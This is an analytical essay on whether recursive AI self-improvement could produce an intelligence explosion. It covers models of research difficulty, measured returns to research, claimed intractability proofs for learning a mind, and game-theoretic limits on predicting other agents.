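### Copies, hardware and the example of Intel

Branwen also objects that an AI can always "design" an equally intelligent one by copying itself. He suspects that Naam implicitly fixes the computation available at each step of his model. Naam could equally well fix the size of each improvement and let the computation grow, in which case progress would not have to converge.

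More hardware can run more copies, so effort accumulates faster. If the amount of hardware doubles every year and the copies divide the work perfectly, capability eventually doubles every year with a difficulty function of A², doubles every two years with A³, and rises by about 0.7 a year with e^A. Exponential growth in hardware, which nobody can sustain indefinitely, therefore produces exponential growth in capability with A² or A³ but only linear growth with e^A.

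The novelist William Hertling, replying to Naam in 2014, accepted his reasons for doubting a sudden takeoff and added that improvements take time to test. He imagined an AI that fills 10,000 computers and wants to try 1,000 ideas, each needing 12 hours of training and checks. With no spare machines, it must try them one at a time, which takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty, when 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies of it. Hertling thought this slower growth could still put the future beyond human control.

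Naam also argued that organisations more intelligent than any person already work on improving themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time, rather than an explosion.

Measurements of that loop don't clearly support him. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over that period, research effort doubled about four times and transistor density about twenty times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If faster chips had made the researchers proportionally faster, progress would have accelerated. It didn't, at least partly because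 faster chips don't make human researchers think faster, though they might speed up an AI that runs on them.

### Felten's logarithm and Benthall's recalcitrance

On the Princeton CITP blog, Felten turned his chess analogy into an equation in which capability grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Raising capability from 10 to 1,000 would then only triple the rate of progress, and over time T capability would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. This corresponds to a difficulty function slightly less steep than A². Felten found this model very plausible but wrote that "we can't know for sure".

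In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) reached a similar curve from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Recalcitrance plays the same role as the slope D′(A) above. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate, as it does with A². Benthall says recalcitrance might rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

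He then tried to show that recalcitrance is high for one essential skill, prediction. He models a predictor as a system that follows Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of a factory's machines have a fault, and an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of faulty machines and 10 per cent of working ones. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. A more intelligent system can't get a better answer from the same evidence and would need more data. If a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy also sounded, the probability would rise to 45 per cent.

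A predictor can improve its accuracy only until it applies the rule perfectly, and its speed only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior beliefs (here, the 1 per cent) without evidence. That leaves better data and more hardware, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't get very far by rewriting its own algorithms, though he says his argument is not decisive.

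Benthall's limits are real, but he doesn't show that any system is close to them. Applying Bayes's rule exactly to many connected variables is NP-hard, so real systems use approximations, and algorithmic research might find better ones. An AI company can also buy more hardware. And computation alone can generate some data, such as the games AlphaZero played against itself.

His point about data is stronger for skills that a system can't practise inside a computer. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (May 2026) argues that a general superintelligence would have to learn from problems that come only from slow, expensive experience of the real world. To learn how a company will respond to a new pricing policy, for example, an AI may have to wait and observe the response.

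### Capability is not an instance size

Felten called his uncertainty about machine design a question in complexity theory. But a hardness theorem describes how difficulty grows with instance size, and A is not an instance size. To get a difficulty function from such a theorem, someone would also have to know how much capability the solution to a larger instance brings.

Suppose somebody proved that finding the best AI design with n adjustable parts takes 2ⁿ steps. The difficulty function would still depend on what each extra part was worth:

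| Capability of the best design with n parts | Difficulty function | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2^A | roughly like log t |
| 2ⁿ | A | exponential |
| 4ⁿ | √A | infinite in finite time |

The same theorem is compatible with a near standstill and with an explosion. It would also be about the *best* design with n parts, whereas self-improvement needs only a better one. (Some authors claim to have proved that a mind is intractable to build under a precise definition of the task, which is a different argument.)

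So people have to measure how the difficulty rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this the central issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment. *Why AI may not foom* describes each possible improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the intellectual work needed to find and implement it. If every improvement makes a system 10 per cent better at research, the improvements arrive faster and faster when each takes 5 per cent more work than the last, but more and more slowly when each takes 20 per cent more.

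### Measured returns to research

Economists usually measure returns to research by how many times the output doubles when total research effort doubles. If the difficulty function is Aᵏ, this number is 1/k. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates when returns are above 1 and slows when they are below 1.

For software, the output is usually efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs for a given result. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that returns for the chess program Stockfish were about 0.8. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled a software explosion in 2025 and considered values for AI from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, with a middle estimate of 1.2. A value of 0.4 corresponds to a difficulty function of A^2.5, which would give slower than linear growth. Values of 1.2 and 3.6 correspond to A^0.83 and A^0.28, and either would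 give an explosion.

Ord notes that a system twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself, so these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He thinks the models may underestimate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

AI research needs experiments, and experiments use chips. A large population of AI researchers can keep making progress on the hardware they have only if more thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, they will have to wait for computing time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below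 1, the shortage of chips limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments may have to be about as large as the leading models, the estimate fell to roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Data from four companies over eleven years can't settle which model is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reasonably suggests testing the question directly. For example, a company could give similar research teams very different computing budgets and compare their progress.

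A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily end the feedback. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into AI research: it can write better software, design better chips, or, together with robots, manufacture more chips. The last requires building factories, so each cycle would take much longer.

### Why rapid growth need not become infinite

When returns are above 1, the growth equation predicts infinite capability after a finite time, such as the 3.4 years in the first table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. Something, perhaps a physical limit, would stop the growth first, but the equation may still describe the years before that quite well.

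Ord also shows that an infinite result is harder to get than the equation suggests. The equation assumes that every tiny gain is immediately available for research. In practice, a person or an AI has to train a new model, design a new chip or at least finish an experiment before one gain can contribute to the next. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to arrive. In AI research, it can be months or years.

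If each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of generations can occur before then and each adds a finite amount. But growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability starts at 10 and each generation takes six months and squares it, capability reaches 10¹⁶ after two years.

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations, so the time per generation would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Suppose AI systems do all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and each doubling of computer speed makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely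 many doublings take four years in total.

If the generation times were instead 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and capability would never become infinite. Ord proves that capability can become infinite only if the total generation time is finite and the total gain in capability is infinite. Even very large gains in each generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

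Hertling's testing delay sets a minimum time for each generation, which rules out an infinite takeoff but not a very fast one. In Solomonoff's example, if no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take almost four years. After that, speed would double every month, or grow by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the default case for a strong feedback loop.

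### What AI companies have measured

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the company's systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March.

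In the September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the figures sceptically. Anthropic's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none entirely on its own. At OpenAI, models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes, and it was no better in July than over the year so far. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR coding tasks of three hours, though Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

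He still expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but with diminishing returns. He estimates from the available data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is a better kind of argument than his analogy with chemistry because new data could prove it wrong, though it could also become outdated more easily. Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that the feedback was not yet strong enough for an explosion, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

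Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that by early November Anthropic now acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR, after studying the company's internal data, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

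If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7. That is a large effect, but we can't tell from one speed-up whether the next will be larger or smaller. METR also relied on Anthropic's private capability index and other unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the figure.

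The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used spending data to reach a different conclusion. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees because he thinks AI research resembles the fields where machines have improved fastest. As in mathematics, a system can often check its results and practise thousands of times. He expects an automated researcher to work day and night at ten times human speed, doing about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, most of that extra work would be wasted unless the company running it also had far more chips for experiments.

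METR's findings shortened many forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He also warns that past observations are noisy and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted dates.

Company statements support the same conclusion but provide less measurement. The personal blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI rated a new Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. It also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected recursive self-improvement to speed up his company's work over the following year. Neither statement shows how fast further improvements are getting harder.

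In a paper that InfoCom describes, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but write that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. With several years of these reports, outsiders could begin to estimate the difficulty function instead of assuming one.

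## Claimed proofs that a mind cannot be found by learning or search

Nobody has derived the difficulty of AI research from a theorem. A few authors have tried a more direct approach, precisely defining the task of finding a mind and arguing that no feasible procedure can carry it out. A sound proof of this kind would rule out not only an intelligence explosion but also reaching human-level AI by training on data.

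The best-known attempt comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so such a system is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could find it in practice.

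### The Ingenia theorem

The theorem is named after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and her data contain no errors. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are written as strings of bits, and s is n bits long. For each situation s, a subset B_s of the set B of all possible behaviours counts as human-like.

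Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is this:

- **Given:** a size limit K, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- **Find:** with probability at least δ(n), a program A, no longer than K, such that Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n) for situations s from D.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. Both δ and ε must be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. These requirements are very weak. Suppose 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so guessing succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1/n², the program only has to beat guessing by one in a million, and the method may fail on most attempts.

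To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample is a pair (x, y), where x has n bits and y is one bit. The problem is to tell which of two cases holds, given a number k and a promise that one of them does. In the perfect case, an efficient program of size at most k always predicts y from x. In the chance case, no program of size at most k predicts y with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. (If c = ½ and n = 10,000, the margin above ½ is about 10⁻³⁰.)

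The two cases are almost as different as they could be, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. If a widely believed conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even one that uses random numbers.

The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, with K = k. Random guessing now scores ½.
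3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If it does noticeably better than ½, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so M will find a program that beats guessing if it has enough attempts. If M succeeds once in a hundred attempts, for example, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is less than 1 per cent. If its successful programs score 51 per cent, a million fresh samples are plenty to tell them from programs that score 50. In the chance case no good program exists, so M cannot find one. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. Hirahara's result rules that out, so M doesn't exist.

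Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They say it will be a "decoy" that behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations, and that people who find it human-like haven't tested it hard enough. They extend the result to general abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't get around the result, since a feasible way to make and combine the pieces would be a feasible way to make the whole.

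### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in step 2, where D stands for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it is any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from Hirahara's samples, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction does not follow.

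The appendix to the original paper requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". On that reading the proof is valid, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, and theorists have long known that some such rules can't be learned. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing a million inputs and outputs doesn't help predict the next output. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the pictures they look at have the regularities of natural scenes.

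Guerzhoy argues that the proof leads to absurd conclusions, because nothing in it depends on the data being about people. If "classifying ImageNet" replaces human-level AI, the same steps show that no method can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. There is a remote possibility that the task really is intractable despite their success, so he adds one that certainly isn't. The proof would also imply that no method can learn to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

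He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If no condition in the formula involves more than two variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The Ingenia theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those distributions.

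Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder by requiring her to handle arbitrary distributions. Making a problem easier in some ways and harder in others doesn't give a bound on the original's difficulty in either direction.

One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains all the unlearnable rules after all. Guerzhoy doubts this. People have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the training data include what they write down, and the problem may become unnatural if the data leave it out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but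 no one would say a learner isn't human-like because it fails at this. People may also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already published as code, which a learner could read.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in preference for some rules over others. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, but one can be far better on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional networks, which made the breakthrough on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, and this suits photographs. The claim that nobody will ever find an equally good bias for human behaviour as a whole is a guess about future research, though it may be right.

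Guerzhoy has not proved that human behaviour is learnable, and doesn't claim to. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

Hirahara's theorem is about the difficulty of finding *short* programs. In the chance case, a program longer than k might still predict y well, and an engineer can buy more memory to fit it. This gap is easier to close, because if one-way functions exist, there are efficient rules that no efficient learner can predict better than chance with a program of any length. The general claim that some rules are unlearnable is therefore fairly secure, but the argument still lacks a step from those rules to people.

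### Whether the authors have met the objection

Guerzhoy considers one defence, which he finds in the original paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. The proof allows only distributions that an efficient process could generate, and human behaviour presumably comes from such a process. But this restriction excludes very little, because it still allows hash functions and endless strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

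In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the original paper, restated its theorem in a psychology journal. They write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. The preprint neither cites Guerzhoy nor gives a reason to think that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution, and they don't seem to have answered him directly elsewhere. Guerzhoy has published his reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the theorem first appeared.

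In a footnote to the restatement, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem rules out prediction only "in a domain-general sense". This qualification softens a claim that was hard to reconcile with the evidence, though it doesn't repair the proof. In 2024 they and their colleagues had written that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments would predict the next one correctly once in 50,000 tries on average. Even small language models do thousands of times better. Predicting ordinary text is a narrower task than behaving like a person, but it is hardly well circumscribed.

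Even a sound proof wouldn't support the remark about the sun, because the theorem is asymptotic and gives no running time in years.

### Evolution as a lucky winner

Anyone who claims that minds are intractable to find has to explain how evolution, which has no foresight, produced one in only a few billion years on one planet.

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that it was luck. The post treats AI design as a search for a program that scores high on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the search takes time that grows exponentially with the program's length. Its reasons are mostly analogies. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand" for solving every problem, and many theorems rule out methods that are too good to be true. Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data, takes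 around T·2ᵀ steps if each program may run for T steps.

If the conjecture is true, evolution had almost no chance of producing human intelligence on any given planet, but in an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere. Suppose it succeeds on one planet in 10³⁰. Every intelligent being would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, just as it would if evolution succeeded on half of all planets. We therefore can't infer from our own existence whether such success is rare or common. This is a *selection effect*, in which we have the evidence only because the outcome was favourable.

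The idea can be tested against the timing of a step. If a step would normally take far longer than the time available, then on the rare planets where it happens, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in that time. According to the post, the Earth has about another 600 million years before trees disappear. If the step happened only 6 million years after everything it needed was in place, the chance of it coming so early would be about 6 in 606, or 1 per cent, which would suggest that the step wasn't so improbable.

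To avoid this problem, the post divides intelligence into an "easy" module that natural selection can improve and a "hard" one that appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to the new hard one. This account would be less plausible if some necessary part of the easy module had appeared just before the lucky step. The best candidate the post offers is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. A wait of 100 million years between hands and the lucky step isn't suspiciously short out of a total of 700 million.

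*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) raises the same difficulty for anyone who thinks that physical processes can't feasibly produce human-level language. Since the Earth did produce it, Guerzhoy argues, they must accept either an exponentially unlikely event or P = NP, and he finds P = NP easier to believe. The choice isn't quite so stark, because intractability concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and evolution had to succeed only once, at one size, with an enormous number of organisms. Replying to a comment on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, its author similarly conceded that human-level AI might be feasible with practical resources even if the general problem is exponential.

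A selection effect removes one piece of evidence that minds are easy to find, but it provides no evidence that they are hard to find, so the conjecture still rests on the analogies. Another commenter objected that a program's complexity is a poor guide to the difficulty of finding it. A random string has maximal complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. The difficulty depends on how rare good programs are, and the designer can use any good program, not just the shortest.

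The author later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified" and referred readers to a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection effects can explain only the lucky steps that our existence required. Crows and octopuses also solve problems, and their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours. We would exist even if they had not become intelligent, so their intelligence is fairly good evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. It leaves open whether the further development of human language and reasoning was a fluke.

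Outside data offer a way around the argument, as the post acknowledges. It predicts that people will get past the hard module by copying it from the brain. Training on human writing is also a kind of copying, but it uses the module's output instead of its wiring. The Ingenia theorem was meant to settle whether that output reveals enough.

### What an isolated program can gain

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist known for data compression, has a short proof of a result about self-improvement. The result concerns *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

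Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly, with no outside input and no random numbers. Starting with the first version and carrying out n − 1 rewrites then produces version n. A description of this procedure contains the first version, the number n and a fixed set of instructions. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the complexity of version n can exceed that of the first version by little more than log₂ n bits. After a billion rewrites, the program can have gained only about 30 bits of complexity.

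Complexity often doesn't measure knowledge or ability, which makes this less damaging than it sounds. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search would be very short but too slow to use. If it rewrote itself into a fast program of equal strength, the improvement would be enormous, but its complexity would barely increase. AlphaZero's trained network got almost all of its skill from computation. The network fills a large file, but in principle its complexity is no more than that of the training program, the rules of the game and the starting number for the random-number generator combined.

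Some abilities do need complexity. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence up to a certain complexity must have roughly that complexity itself, because for any predictor, one can write a slightly longer program that computes the predictor's next guess and always does the opposite. An isolated self-improver can therefore never learn to predict every computable sequence. It also can't discover facts that don't follow from what it started with, such as the shape of a coastline it has never seen. This limit is close to Benthall's point about data.

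Mahoney's bound holds however long a program runs, so extra computing power can't exceed it. Extra power still helps, because the bound leaves so much room for improvement. A program that takes in data can exceed the bound at once. Reading one megabyte of text that can't be compressed may add up to 8 million bits, compared with 30 from a billion rewrites on its own. Storing a megabyte of coin tosses might add as many bits without making the program more capable. AI companies train their systems on text, code and the results of experiments, so the bound hardly applies to those systems.

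### What a sound proof would need

A proof that people can't find a mind by learning would first need a mathematical definition of the behaviour to be learned. The definition has to cover a whole class of distributions, because hardness results don't apply to one fixed distribution, such as the behaviour of everyone alive today, just as they don't apply to a single instance of a problem. If the class is too wide, it includes hash functions, and the result has little to do with people. The class would have to be narrow enough to describe creatures like us, and the proof would have to show that typical members of the class are hard to learn, not just the worst ones.

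It would also have to cover learners with a bias suited to that class, and learners that can read textbooks and run experiments as well as watch people behave. To support a forecast about the coming decades, it would have to state how many steps learning takes at realistic problem sizes. It would also have to be consistent with the fact that children acquire human behaviour from a modest amount of data, with the help of whatever bias evolution gave them.

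Even such a proof might not apply to superintelligence. Dr. Ingenia's program has to act as people do, but a system can be better than people at chess or research without acting like them.

Guerzhoy thinks it is worth formalising sceptical arguments even when the proofs fail, because this makes the errors easier to find. He expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, it will be before anyone proves that one is possible.

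## Predicting and outplaying other agents

A superintelligence would have to deal with people, companies and other machines, all of which respond to what it does, and complexity might limit it here too. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It usually describes rational behaviour as an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. For many games, finding an equilibrium seems to be intractable. According to this objection, if no mind can calculate how rational agents will act, no mind can reliably outplay the rest.

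### Games that are easy to solve

Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. If both show heads, Bob pays Alice $3. If both show tails, he pays her $1. If the coins differ, she pays him $2. A predictable player would lose, so both should choose at random, but not necessarily with equal chances.

If Alice shows heads with probability p, her average gain is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 when Bob shows heads and (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p when he shows tails. She wants the largest average gain v she can guarantee whatever he does, so v can't exceed either expression. Her best choice is p = 3/8, which makes both equal to −1/8. Bob can hold her to that average by showing heads 3/8 of the time. These two strategies are the equilibrium, and the *value* of the game to Alice is a loss of 12.5 cents a round.

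The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player wins the other loses. Finding v means solving a linear program, which maximises a quantity under limits that never multiply one unknown by another. Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method for linear programs in 1979 (Chen, Deng and Teng, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, 2007). Two-player zero-sum games can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But a full strategy for chess specifies a move for every position, so the table for chess is far too large to write down, and chess on large boards remains provably hard.

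### Games that are hard to solve

Most conflicts are not zero-sum. Two firms in a price war can both lose money, and two countries can both gain from a treaty. In a zero-sum game, Alice can work out her strategy without knowing Bob's, because whatever hurts him helps her equally. In other games, her best strategy depends on his, which depends on hers. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but his proof gave no fast way to find one.

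Theorists classify this problem using a puzzle about arrows. The puzzle has a huge set of points, each with at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. You know where one line starts, and you have to find the end of a line. An end must exist, and a short program can compute the neighbours of any point. But if the points have n-bit labels, there may be 2ⁿ of them, so following the line could take exponentially many steps. PPAD, which stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed", is the class of search problems that can be efficiently translated into this puzzle. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a well-known method for two-player games, follows a line of this kind and takes exponential time in the worst case.

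In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou published a proof that finding an equilibrium in games with four players is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Aaronson explains that the problem can't be NP-complete because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The evidence for hardness is somewhat weaker than for NP-complete problems, because PPAD might be easy even if P ≠ NP.

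Finding a *good* equilibrium is NP-hard. Two firms might each earn $1 million if both adopt technical standard X, and $10 million if both adopt Y. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a firm that switches alone ends up with an incompatible product. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2003 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff reaches a given amount. The task is easier when players can follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. With two players, a linear program can then find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

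Players may also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, reaching ε = ½ is simple. Alice starts with any strategy, Bob finds his best reply to it, and Alice finds her best reply to his. Bob then always plays his reply, and Alice tosses a coin to choose between her two strategies. Each plays a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than ½ by changing. The best polynomial-time methods get ε down to about ⅓.

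For smaller errors, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a method that takes around n^(log n/ε²) steps for a game with n strategies per player, where ε is the error allowed. This grows more slowly than any exponential, but with 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1 the method takes about 10²⁰⁷⁰ steps, far more than the roughly 10⁶⁰² needed to try every combination of strategies that the two players might mix. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe a proof by Aviad Rubinstein that, under suitable assumptions, no method's step count can grow much more slowly than this once ε is a small enough constant.

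These are all worst-case results. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium of a *random* two-player game, though they also show that adding a little randomness to a hard game probably doesn't make it easy.

If nobody can find a game's equilibrium, a superintelligence's opponents probably haven't found it either, and they may be making mistakes that a better player can exploit.

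### When rational players can't predict each other

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves a limit on prediction that does not depend on computing power. In their example, two people each show one side of a coin once a day. Player A wins if the coins match, player B wins if they differ, and the loser buys the winner a snack. The type of snack depends on which sides they show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

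Suppose A and B each show heads or tails, and A wants to match B while B wants to differ. If A expects B to show tails, A will show tails for certain. If B is good at predicting, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when heads and tails are exactly equally attractive. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's preferences over the four possible outcomes must make heads and tails equally attractive at exactly that probability. When the strength of those preferences can take any value in a continuous range, the chance of such a coincidence is zero.

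The theorem extends this to players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn from past rounds. In some games, at least one player's forecasts will be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, however long they play. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the result among proven limits on what AI can infer from experience, separately from limits on computation.

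The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from their moves. A person facing a superintelligence has habits and usually can't predict the machine well enough to make its forecasts wrong. The machine might also learn about the person from other sources, such as their emails. Foster and Young add that even when the players can't predict each other, an outside observer may see regularities in their average behaviour.

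### Winning without an equilibrium

A player can beat a weaker opponent without calculating an equilibrium, and may even do better by ignoring it. Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss:

| Reply | Wins | Losses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
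| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Each a third of the time (equilibrium) | 33% | 33% | 0 |

Always playing paper earns about 100 points over 1,000 rounds, while equilibrium play earns nothing on average. But the player first has to notice the opponent's bias toward rock, and it takes about 200 rounds for the extra rocks to reach roughly twice the typical variation from chance. Always playing paper is also risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. A cautious player could follow the equilibrium 90 per cent of the time and play paper the rest of the time, which would earn an average of 0.01 points a round and risk an average loss of at most 0.1.

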